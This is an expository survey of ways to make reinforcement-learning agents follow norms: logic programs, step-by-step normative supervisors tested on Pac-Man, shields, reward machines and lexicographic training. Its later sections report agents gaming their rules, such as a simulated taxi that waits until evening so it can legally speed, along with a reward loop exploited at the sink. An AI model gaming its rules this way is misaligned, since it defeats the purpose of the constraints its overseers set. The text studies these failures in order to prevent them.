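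Promises are harder to capture in a reward than some other kinds of context. A reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot penalise a broken promise unless the state records the promise. Rules about whole plans can refer to earlier events, so they handle promises more naturally.

### Disagreement and incomparable goods

People also disagree about which rules to adopt. Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This cautious policy is hard to apply to a robot that must decide what to do with the cup tonight, because waiting is also a decision.

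Another reply is to keep a separate program for each person. Ana's could put avoiding breakages first and Ben's could put saving time first, and each of them could check their own. If one of the available plans is ranked first or tied for first in everyone's program, the robot could choose it. Keeping the programs separate shows where people disagree, which pooling their votes would hide, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. If Ana ranks the fast plan last and Ben ranks the careful plan last, neither plan is best for both, and the household needs a vote, a compromise or a house rule. Numerical rewards have the same problem, and a designer can likewise fit a separate reward model for each person.

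Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar conflict within one person, who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good. Neither a scalar reward nor a set of weak constraints can represent this. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding makes all obligations comparable, and suggest systems such as asprin as an alternative.

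The partial orders that asprin allows can represent the gap, but this helps the person only if the agent then shows them the options instead of taking the first one the solver finds.

### Concepts that resist definition

A rule such as "be helpful" needs a predicate for helpfulness, which nobody has defined satisfactorily. Philosophers call concepts like helpfulness, honesty and health "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such concepts are not simple, observable features of a situation. To judge whether an action was helpful, we must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it.

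This objection is more serious for logic programs than for numerical rewards. A reward model can learn from examples of helpful answers without anybody defining "helpful", which is a large part of its appeal. But its users then have no definition to check, and may not notice that it has learned to favour long answers. A logic program can leave a term undefined, as Sergot's version of the British Nationality Act did with "good character", and let a person decide each case. That is practical for citizenship applications but less so for a robot that makes hundreds of small decisions an hour.

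Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest combining language models, which have absorbed much of how people use such words, with a more structured model that reasons with the language models' judgements. A program could then contain a readable rule about `helpful(X)` while a network determined what counts as helpful. The rule would show how much helpfulness matters compared with, say, honesty, but a reader would have to test the network on examples to learn what either word means in practice.

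### Are preferences the wrong place to start?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an AI system should aim at preferences, even if a better notation could capture them. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot. Preferences therefore shift with the setting, and they change as people learn, reflect or get used to bad conditions. For example, someone who has lived under oppression may have stopped wanting freedom. Preferences can also be morally unacceptable, and a system that aims to satisfy future preferences has an incentive to manipulate them.

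Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose describing human decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by several separate standards, weigh those standards against each other as far as they can, and then decide. A logic program has a similar structure. Definitions such as `owned` do the evaluating, weights and priority levels do the weighing, and the solver picks the plan. This keeps the standards visibly separate, whereas a single reward merges them. But the program leaves out the reasons for its weights. `[1@2, X]` doesn't include the reason a cup matters more than nine minutes, so a reader can't tell from the program whether the ranking should still hold when the nine minutes would delay an ambulance.

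Their main recommendation is to align each system with standards that suit its role, and to have the people it affects negotiate those standards. On this view, a household robot needs something like a job description, not a complete account of what Ana and Ben want from life. The job description might include protecting people's belongings, admitting to any damage and asking before throwing things away. Obligations fit this approach well, because Ana can agree that the robot must tell guests about broken cups even if she would privately prefer it to keep quiet.

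Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, in which people readily trade one consideration against another. The objection is therefore weakest for the kind of task most of the programs described so far perform. It is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant that helps someone for years, because the standard for that role is to be a "good assistant", which is as hard to define as "helpful".

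## How can a program overrule a learned policy as it acts?

A written job description has no effect on a robot whose actions come from a trained network. One remedy is to leave the network unchanged and add a program that can veto its choices at every step. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built such a program in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

### One decision, step by step

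Many trained policies contain a score $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. It estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action. Without a supervisor, the agent takes the action with the highest score. With one, a decision goes like this:

1. The policy scores the available actions.
2. A labelling function turns the current situation into facts, such as `within_reach(cup)`.
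3. The program applies the norms to these facts and works out which actions comply.
4. The agent takes the compliant action with the highest score.
5. If no action complies, the program works out which actions violate the norms least, and the agent takes the highest-scoring of those.

Suppose the household robot has learned to hurry, and Gus's cup is within reach:

| Action | Learned score | Complies? |
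|---|---|---|
| Snatch the cup | 9 | no |
| Lift the cup slowly | 7 | yes |
| Wait | 2 | yes |

The robot lifts the cup slowly. If the household drops the norm, the robot will go back to snatching without retraining, because its score of 9 for snatching never changed.

The fifth step depends on how the program measures a violation. The first supervisor used defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations whose rules allow exceptions. When no action complies, it scores each action by assuming that the action is obligatory and subtracting the number of rules this defeats from the number it applies. The result therefore depends on how many rules someone happened to write. For example, the robot might have to either drop a guest's cup or let a hot pan touch Ana's arm. With two rules against dropping the cup (one about crockery, one about guests' belongings) and one against burning people, burning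 Ana gets the better score. Hatschka and colleagues built a second supervisor from weak constraints, whose priority levels can rank preventing an injury above saving any number of cups.

### How a shield differs

A shield also blocks actions while an agent is running, but engineers compute it beforehand from a model of the environment and a requirement in temporal logic. In the simplest kind, an algorithm marks every state that breaks the requirement. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. If the model is right, an agent that starts in an unmarked state will never break the requirement. Other shields only keep the probability of a violation below a limit.

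A normative supervisor checks each action against the norms in the current situation, without a model of what happens next. It can therefore work in an environment that nobody has modelled and accept new norms while the agent is running, but it cannot guarantee that the agent will still have a compliant action one step later. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, add that the temporal logic behind most shields cannot properly express contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when another obligation is violated, such as the duty to tell a guest about a cup one should not have broken.

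### Three diets for Pac-Man

Both supervisors played the video game Pac-Man, in a maze of 20 by 11 cells. Pac-Man gets 10 points for each of 97 food pellets, loses 1 point per move, and wins 500 points for finishing the food. Two ghosts wander about at random, and touching one ends the game and costs 500 points. After Pac-Man eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The norms forbid some of these profitable meals:

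- **Vegan:** Pac-Man must not eat any ghost.
- **Vegetarian:** Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost. (The orange one counts as cheese.)
- **Weak vegan:** Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating one.

The weak vegan program puts the obligation about the blue ghost at level 3 and the other two obligations at level 2. It also needs a record of whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, because the current positions do not show this. Once Pac-Man has eaten one, the supervisor adds that fact to the program at every later step.

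The policy trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 test games under each set of norms. Hatschka and colleagues published these results, with the highest score in brackets:

| Norms | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | defeasible logic | 90.7% | 1,210 (1,708) | 0.023 / 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | answer sets | 91.2% | 1,217 (1,538) | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
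| Vegetarian | defeasible logic | 94.0% | 1,414 (1,742) | 0.01 / 0.79 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | answer sets | 90.6% | 1,366 (1,751) | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan | answer sets | 89.9% | 1,204 (1,731) | 0.002 / 0.043 | 6.7 s |

With no supervisor, the same kind of policy won 90.9% of its games, scored 1,608 on average and ate 1.74 ghosts per game. The vegan norms therefore cut ghost-eating by about 98% and barely lowered the win rate. Most of the drop in score is the lost bonus for ghosts that Pac-Man no longer eats.

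The third row appears to be a mistake. Its figures match a preliminary trial in which Neufeld and colleagues used only 100 training games and 100 test games. Their full run gave 89.3% wins, an average score of 1,344 and no blue ghosts eaten. On those figures, the answer set version won slightly more vegetarian games than the older supervisor. Hatschka and colleagues had suggested that their version won less often because their Pac-Man would lose rather than eat a ghost, but that explanation is unnecessary if the full run is the right comparison.

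Most of the differences between the two supervisors are too small to mean much. Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 vegan games under one and 31 under the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference in speed is clearer, as the answer set version took about a third less time.

Pac-Man's average score was 13 points lower under the weak vegan norms than under the vegan norms. Pac-Man won 13 fewer of the 1,000 games, and since losing instead of winning lowers a game's score by at least 1,000 points, those losses account for the whole difference. A difference of 13 wins is again within the range of chance. Hatschka and colleagues attribute the lower average to the compulsory stops, which take time. But Pac-Man ate only about 45 ghosts in these games, so the stops lowered the total score by about 45 points, or 0.045 points per game.

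The norms also reveal little about the policy's own preferences. Neufeld and colleagues trained a second policy, which could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and so learned to avoid both. Without any supervisor, it ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and scored 1,208, almost the same as the first policy under vegan norms. The two would look similar in play, and nothing in the vegan norms shows that the first policy heads for ghosts whenever the supervisor is off.

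### One norm, many moves

"Do not eat ghosts" forbids an outcome, but Pac-Man can only choose to go north, south, east or west, or to stop. Applying the rule therefore requires working out which of these actions could lead to eating a ghost. Because the ghosts move unpredictably, both supervisors forbid any action that might lead to eating one.

If Pac-Man goes east, for instance, it may meet a scared ghost that is already in the next cell or in one of three cells around it. That makes four dangerous positions for each direction and four more for standing still, or 20 combinations of move and position per ghost. In the notation of the earlier examples, one of them might look like this:

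```
:~ -forb(east), pacman(X,Y), scared_ghost(X+2,Y). [1@2, east]
```

The line adds a penalty if the program fails to forbid going east when a scared ghost is two cells to the east. Hatschka and colleagues left the action of eating out of their final program and wrote only prohibitions on moves, so the program gives coordinates without stating whether Pac-Man may eat ghosts. The coordinates also depend on how the game works. If a new version let ghosts move two cells at a time, the norm would stay the same but the rules would no longer enforce it. Hatschka and colleagues suggest adding software that works out which actions fulfil a norm, but have not built it.

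The defeasible-logic version states the norm on its own line. Separate rules state when going north counts as eating a ghost, and turn the ban on eating into a ban on going north. This is easier to read, but Neufeld (2024) points out in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that it works only for prohibitions. In one example from the paper, bandits attack a merchant, who must negotiate by either unloading goods or singing. If the program turned this obligation into one to unload and another to sing, the two would conflict, because the merchant can take only one action at a time.

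Neufeld solves this by adding each action to the program as a fact and testing whether it violates a norm. It does if the program can derive an obligation but cannot derive that the merchant has met it. The program can derive `negotiate` from unloading and from singing but not from fighting, so only the first two comply. The designer still has to list everything that counts as negotiating. If the list omits offering the bandits a share of the profits, a merchant who makes that offer violates the norm.

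### Cornered while obeying every rule

Pac-Man sometimes ate ghosts under vegan norms because it had no compliant move left. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens only in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance. Each step into these positions can comply with the norms, and the supervisor checks only one step at a time, so it doesn't intervene until every remaining move violates them.

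The supervisor's records helped to find these cases because it saved the positions and the possible moves whenever no compliant move was available. Based on these reports from the 100-game trials, the researchers added a norm against entering four risky places in the maze when a ghost was near. One risk was that Pac-Man and the blue ghost could reach a power pellet together, so that the ghost became scared and Pac-Man ate the ghost in the same step. No norm had applied just before that step because the ghost was not yet scared.

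With the extra norm, the vegetarian Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. After more training, it ate none in the 1,000-game run even without that norm. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the better policy had little reason to visit the dead end, which contains no food. How often an agent gets cornered therefore depends on its policy as well as the norms, and retraining can bring the problem back.

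Looking several moves ahead would catch more of these traps, but it needs a model of the ghosts and much more computation. At each step, Pac-Man has up to five choices and each of the two ghosts has up to four, so there are up to 80 outcomes after one step and 512,000 after three. A shield does this computation in advance, but even if its designers ignore the food, which the norm does not mention, Pac-Man and the ghosts can occupy up to 220³ (about 10.6 million) combinations of cells.

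### Scores learned without the norms

A policy scores actions as if the agent will be free to carry on as it did in training. If the supervisor later blocks the second half of a plan, the first half may have been pointless. In Neufeld's example, a self-driving car plans a route along a private road. The supervisor stops it at the entrance, and the car has to turn round, though a legal route from the start would have been quicker. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must break a rule whether it continues or reverses.

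Overruling a learned policy can make an agent perform much worse, as an experiment with Pac-Man shows. Neufeld and colleagues added a "cautious" norm that forbade Pac-Man from entering cells with power pellets. Ghosts then never become scared, so Pac-Man can never eat one. It can still win, because power pellets do not count as food, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The policy kept giving its highest score to moves through the forbidden cells, and when the supervisor removed those moves, the next-best action was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood still until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. The forbidden cells also created new dead ends. A shield's guarantee would not have prevented these problems, because it covers compliance with the norm, not the game score.

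In another variant, the ban on eating ghosts lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had broken it. Pac-Man broke the ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in all, compared with 43 under the ordinary vegan norms. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the rewards available after a first violation taught the policy to get into positions where that violation was unavoidable. The supervisor would have allowed this, because it permits the least bad action when no action complies. But Pac-Man ate ghosts in at most 43 games under the ordinary norms, so the increase to 55 could also be chance.

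### Training with the norms, and other replies

The most direct reply is to let the policy learn about the norms during training, through a separate penalty for each violation. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, tried this on a miniature Pac-Man board of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, using 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games:

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts per game |
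|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Game score only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Game score and norms | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Game score and norms | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Adding a supervisor to the ordinary policy stopped it from eating ghosts but made it play much worse. The vegan norms had not had this effect in the large maze, perhaps because Pac-Man could usually take another route when blocked. Training with the norms produced a better player, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the supervisor with this training gave the best results on wins and score, and the player ate only one ghost, again because of the power-pellet quirk.

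The combination is not always best. In a 2024 paper on the merchant, Neufeld trained an agent to minimise its expected violations over the whole journey. On one map, the merchant could either enter a forbidden area or avoid it and later have no choice but to cross two others. It learned to enter the first area. A one-step supervisor would veto that move because a compliant one is available, and the merchant would then commit two violations instead of one. The trained merchant's choice also depends on the discount factor. If the two later violations were both ten steps away and $\gamma$ were 0.9, they would count as $2 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.7 of an immediate violation, so the merchant would avoid the first area and cross the other two later.

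Running a theorem prover at every step also takes time, so Neufeld computed the number of violations in advance for every combination of relevant facts and actions and stored the results in a table. Building the table took 484 milliseconds for the merchant's program, and using it cut training time by more than 99%. But the table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no fact. Twenty facts give about a million combinations and 40 give about a trillion, so a household robot could not store every case.

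Other researchers change or check the policy before it acts. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) trains agents to minimise penalties for violations. Its case studies include obligations that extend over time, which the defeasible-logic supervisor cannot handle. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents one algorithm that checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that modifies a policy until it meets them. It illustrates both algorithms on small grid worlds and simplified models of neural policies.

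In a 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz trains agents under the supervision of advisers that represent different stakeholders. A reasoning module weighs the advisers' arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation, and the agent learns from the module's decisions. Alcaraz tests the design on simulated taxis. The norms have to be explicit, and people often have to write both the norms and the reasons for exceptions by hand, so the thesis presents an algorithm that extracts such reasons automatically. Alcaraz also warns that an agent trained on norms can learn to evade them.

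## How can a program train a policy?

A robot supervised by a program still gives its highest score to snatching the cup, so the program has to stop it every time. Designers can instead use the program during training, so that the robot learns to lift cups slowly and doesn't need to be stopped. The program's influence then depends on how the designers turn its rules into a form a learning algorithm can use.

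### Paying for kept rules

The simplest way is to apply the program to what the robot has just done and turn the penalties into a reward. If the program deducts 61 points for a broken cup and 1 point for each minute, a fast plan that takes two minutes and breaks a cup scores −63, while a careful plan that takes nine minutes and breaks nothing scores −9, so training favors the careful plan.

The designer also has to decide when to give the reward. Suppose the robot earns 10 points whenever it puts the cup in the sink. It can repeatedly put the cup in and lift it out, earning 10 points every other move while the plates stay on the table. As with a broken promise, the reward can depend on past events only if something records them.

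### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps that record. It is a finite-state machine, which means that it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events happen. A labelling function turns each step of the robot's behaviour into events, and the machine pays rewards on its transitions. This one asks the robot to clear the cup and then wipe the table:

| State of the machine | Event | Next state | Reward |
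|---|---|---|---|
| cup not cleared | cup in sink | cup cleared | 0 |
| cup cleared | table wiped | finished | 1 |
| either of these | cup broken | failed | 0 |

All other events leave the state unchanged. Wiping the table first earns nothing, and neither does moving the cup in and out of the sink. The policy receives the machine's state as an extra input, so it can learn to reach for the cup in one state and the cloth in the other. (If the labelling function misses a breakage, the machine pays as if the cup were whole.)

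People usually write these machines by hand, but *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses ILASP to learn them from an agent's experience. The agent moves around a grid of coloured, numbered checkpoints. Each run produces a trace of the checkpoints the agent stepped on, and ILASP looks for a machine that fits all the traces.

Earlier systems of this kind could refer only to individual checkpoints. To track which of $n$ yellow checkpoints the agent has visited, such a machine may need a state for every combination, or up to $2^n$ states (64 for six checkpoints). ILASP's search also becomes harder. With six states, 13 checkpoints and at most two edges from one state to another, it has to consider 40 possible edges and 1,040 possible conditions on them. Ardon and colleagues added conditions such as "any blue checkpoint" and "all yellow checkpoints". One state can then cover the whole yellow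 part of a task, while a list records what the agent has visited since entering that state.

They trained a separate policy for each state of the machine and compared the two kinds of machine on three tasks:

| Task | With "any" and "all" | Individual checkpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| Visit both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | learned the best policy | learned the best policy, but more slowly |
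| Visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, without touching lava | learned the task | learned it about equally well |
| Visit any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | learned the task | ran out of time |

An ordinary learning algorithm without memory failed the first task. A network with its own memory scored high but did not find the best policy. The learned machine also transferred to grids with four and six yellow checkpoints, where the agent learned much faster with it than from scratch.

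These machines are short enough to read, but "all yellow checkpoints" can only mean all those the agent has encountered, because the system collects its list of objects from the traces. A household robot that learned "clear all cups" this way could treat its task as finished while a cup remained on a shelf it had never visited.

### A separate value for each priority level

Adding up penalties merges the priority levels into one number. An agent can keep them apart by learning one estimate for each level and comparing actions level by level. Alcaraz trains simulated taxis this way, with one estimate for future norm violations and another for future reward. In an example from the thesis, a customer is waiting by a road where stopping is forbidden, there is a parking space nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

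| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

The taxi discards the two actions that lead to a violation, then picks the better of the other two and drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

As with gambles under strict priority levels, the smallest difference in expected violations outweighs any reward. Learned estimates are also never exact, so if two equally safe actions have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, the taxi discards one of them because of an estimation error. Alcaraz therefore adds some slack, $\delta$, and keeps every action whose expected violations are within $\delta$ of the lowest. Suppose three actions have expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Without slack, the taxi takes the first. With $\delta = 0.3$, it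 keeps the first two and takes the second because its reward is higher.

On a map where a short cut crossed the pavement, a taxi with $\delta = 1$ took the short cut and committed one violation, while the strict taxi obeyed the norm and earned less. But this slack applies separately to every decision, so the method does not limit a taxi with $\delta = 1$ to one violation per trip.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the slack to whole policies instead. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns at level $i$, the policies that survive that level are

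$$\Pi_{i+1} = \{\pi \in \Pi_i : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_i} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\}$$

A slack of 0.02 broken cups per evening rules out the fast plan but allows both the careful plan and the brisk plan, which has a 1% risk. Of these two, the brisk plan ranks higher because it is faster. This seems close to what most people would want.

Slack can make the robot's choice between two policies depend on a third that it doesn't choose, because each policy is compared with the best one available. Suppose the slack is 0.02 broken cups. Plan X breaks 0.03 cups on average and takes two minutes, while plan Y breaks 0.015 and takes four. The difference in breakage is within the slack, so the robot chooses X, which is faster. If the careful plan, which breaks nothing and takes nine minutes, becomes available, X exceeds the slack and is ruled out. The robot then chooses Y, which is within the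 slack and faster than the careful plan.

Learning with such thresholds is also less reliable than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the value of the situations that follow. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the equation does not apply to the earlier methods for ordered objectives, which therefore had no theoretical guarantees. Some agents trained with these methods never reached their goal.

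### A norm as a limit on the search

Designers can also keep the reward for the task itself and use the norm to restrict which policies the algorithm may consider. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start with a policy that satisfies an obligation, such as reaching the goal without entering a hazard with a probability of at least 85%. Their algorithm then goes through the situations one at a time:

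1. Calculate the probability of fulfilling the obligation from each situation under the current policy.
2. For the situation in hand, work out what that probability would be after each available action.
3. Discard the actions that fall below the limit.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.

The algorithm stops when no single change helps, so it may not find the best policy. It found the best one in a test environment with four situations but stopped short of it on a grid with six. Makarova and Abbas then let it make some changes at random. With the 85% obligation, the most successful setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

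Makarova and Abbas's argument that every update keeps the policy within the limit appears to have a gap. Suppose the robot carries a cup from the table to the counter with a 90% chance of success. It can then carry the cup to the sink slowly, which always succeeds, or quickly, which succeeds 85% of the time. Switching from the slow way to the quick way meets the 85% limit measured from the counter, but it lowers the whole trip's chance of success from 90% to 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Makarova and Abbas also test the finished policy against the formula, and the example shows why that test is needed. Both the algorithm and the test need a complete model of the environment.

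### Rules as advice

Rewards for finished tasks are sparse, so an agent may act for a long time without learning anything. If a task takes ten correct actions in a row, with five choices at each step, an agent that picks at random succeeds about once in 10 million attempts. Rules can shorten the search by suggesting which actions to try.

Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used answer set rules that other researchers had learned in small, easy versions of a task. In one task, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and one of the rules is:

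```
pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X,Y), notcarrying.
```

When the agent explores, it normally picks an action at random. Here, each action the rules recommend gets a weight of $\rho$ and every other action gets $1 - \rho$. With $\rho = 0.8$ and one recommendation among five actions, the agent follows the advice 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 50% of the time, instead of 20%. If the rules recommended the right action every time, ten correct actions in a row would happen about once in 1,000 attempts.

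When the agent is not exploring, it multiplies each action's learned score by $1 + \epsilon w$, where $w$ is the action's weight and $\epsilon$ is the exploration rate, which falls during training. Suppose the recommended action has a score of 0.5 and another has 0.6. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the scores become 0.70 and 0.66, and the agent follows the advice. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, they become about 0.54 and 0.61, and it follows its own estimate. (The rewards in these tasks were never negative. With penalties for broken cups, scores could fall below zero, and multiplying them would push the agent away from the recommended action.)

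The rules for the key task came from 5-by-5 grids with one key. On 8-by-8 grids with two or four keys, the advised agent clearly outperformed an unadvised agent and one trained with a reward machine. It was also the only one to earn an acceptable score on 16-by-16 grids with one or two keys, but all three did badly there with four keys. The advised agent also earned the highest average in an office world, where it had to deliver coffee and mail or patrol three rooms. Applying the rules added at most about 5% to the training time. Trusting them too much, with $\rho$ close to 1, made the results worse because rules from small grids were not always right in large ones.

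Rules can also simplify learning by sorting situations into a few groups, so that the agent learns one set of scores per group. Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026) tested this in *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*. For stacking 20 blocks in order, they needed only six groups, such as "the unfinished tower has the wrong blocks on top". They repeated each experiment 20 times. In the last 500 attempts of a typical run, the agent succeeded 97% of the time with the groups and never without them. In three navigation tasks, it succeeded in all of the last 500 attempts with the groups and in 2% to 4% without them. Designers need to know a good deal about the task to choose such groups, and the best policy the groups allow may not be the best one overall.

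Advice does not change the reward. A designer's advice to "lift cups slowly" would speed up learning if slow lifting earned more reward than snatching. If snatching earned more, the robot would probably end up snatching despite the advice.

### What a single reward cannot express

A large enough weight per cup preserves the strict ranking of finished plans of limited length, but for any weight, a small enough risk of breakage can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example with $W = 100$. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too. Except in trivial cases, such as when the levels always agree, no weighted sum can reproduce a ranking based on strict priority levels, so no single reward can either.

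Even when a reward ranks the right policy first, its ranking of the others affects what the robot ends up doing, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some reward will rank first any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. The designer could give the robot 1 point whenever it does what that policy would do, but would have to know the policy in advance.

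Skalse and Abate find the same limit for two other kinds of goal. A cautious designer might prefer 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and no reward given step by step can express that preference in general. Such a reward also usually can't express requirements about what the agent could do, such as always being able to get back to where it started.

Reward functions also cannot express some goals that involve no risk. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any of four directions, as long as it always moves in the same one. If the reward can depend only on the agent's position and action, no reward makes exactly those four policies the best.

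A smaller case shows why. Suppose the robot has to clean the kitchen and then the bathroom using a different cloth for each, and has one red cloth and one blue. Let the rewards be $a$ for red and $b$ for blue in the kitchen, and $c$ for red and $d$ for blue in the bathroom. The two acceptable policies, red then blue and blue then red, should both earn the maximum, $M$, so $a + d = M$ and $b + c = M$. Adding these gives $a + b + c + d = 2M$. Using red in both rooms earns $a + c$ and using blue in both earns $b + d$, which also add up to $2M$. Neither can be more than $M$, so both must be exactly $M$. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies equally good therefore makes the two unhygienic ones just as good.

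A logic program needs only one line:

```
:- used(C, kitchen), used(C, bathroom).
```

A reward machine also solves the problem, because it can record which cloth the robot used in the kitchen and give a point for using the other one in the bathroom.

For small environments with a known model, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward. They also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, which matters for a robot that will be sold to many households.

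### Goals without a deadline

Temporal logic can express goals with no time limit, such as "eventually reach the door" or "never break a cup". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for such goals from finite experience unless it assumes something about the environment.

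Suppose a dishwasher has two unlabelled buttons and the robot has to get the door open eventually. One button sometimes opens the door, the other sometimes jams it for good, and each press has a probability $p$ of doing anything at all. A robot that always presses the right button will succeed in the end. But the chance that it sees any effect in $N$ presses during training is at most

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

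If $p$ is one in a million, the robot has about a 1% chance of seeing the door jam in 10,000 presses. In the other 99% of cases it has to guess, and half the time it will choose the button that eventually jams the door. More training helps with this dishwasher, but another dishwasher could always have a smaller $p$.

A deadline removes the problem. If the door has to open within 60 presses, even the right button succeeds less than 0.01% of the time, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. Yang and colleagues show that goals like this, which are always met or failed within a fixed number of steps, are the only ones that allow the guarantee. A designer can replace "never break a cup" with "break no cup in the next hour", but the new goal gives the robot no reason to avoid causing damage that shows up later.

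### Obeying a norm by switching it off

Training can also produce a policy that satisfies every rule but defeats the purpose of one. In one version of Alcaraz's taxi environment, there is no penalty for time until a passenger is on board, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late and may break the speed limit. The trained taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger so that it could drive fast. It committed no violations and earned 140.5 points, the most possible without a violation.

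Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. In the formal definition, an agent acts against a norm while an exception suspends it, and has no good excuse. The test cases accept two excuses:

- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and the agent has no route to its goal that complies with the norm.
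- The agent triggered the exception on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and every compliant route there would have triggered it.

(Read literally, the definition demands both excuses at once, which could hardly ever happen.)

To discourage avoidance, Alcaraz adds levels to the ordered choice of actions. The simplest version, Lex, first minimises violations, then cases in which the agent acts against a norm that it switched off itself, and only then maximises reward. An agent counts as having switched off a norm if another action would have made the norm's exception less likely. Under Lex-C, the agent also tries to reach as many goals as possible and prefers compliant routes to them, even if someone else triggered the exception. Lex-O is more lenient when the agent triggered an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal.

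Alcaraz tested the three versions and a policy that only maximises reward on six small decision problems:

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's only route | drive on the pavement | right | right | right | right |
| The same, but there is a longer way round | take the longer way | wrong | wrong | right | right |
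| An energy system can use too little shared power so that it may buy extra | use the normal amount | wrong | right | right | right |
| The same, but it can give the unused power to neighbours | share the power, then buy extra | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| A tram can wait for more passengers, then speed because it is late | leave on time | wrong | right | right | right |
| The same at a busy stop, where waiting serves a second goal | wait, but keep to the speed limit | wrong | right | right | right |

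The scores are therefore 1, 4, 5 and 6 out of 6. They show that the added levels do what Alcaraz intended, but the problems have only a few steps each, involve no chance, and come from the person who designed the methods. The desired answers are also debatable. Alcaraz suggests that anyone who disagrees about the fourth problem should use Lex-C, which would then get all six right. None of the versions covers two agents that switch off norms for each other.

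### What has the network learned?

A reader could, in principle, have predicted the taxi's evening trips from the rules, because the rules rewarded waiting. Other failures cannot be seen in the program. Suppose that on every training evening, guests' cups stood on coasters and residents' cups did not. The program penalises breaking guests' cups, defines ownership correctly and never mentions coasters. In training, a network that learns to be careful around coasters earns the same reward as one that learns to be careful with guests' belongings. The first time Gus puts his cup straight on the table, a robot running the first network snatches it.

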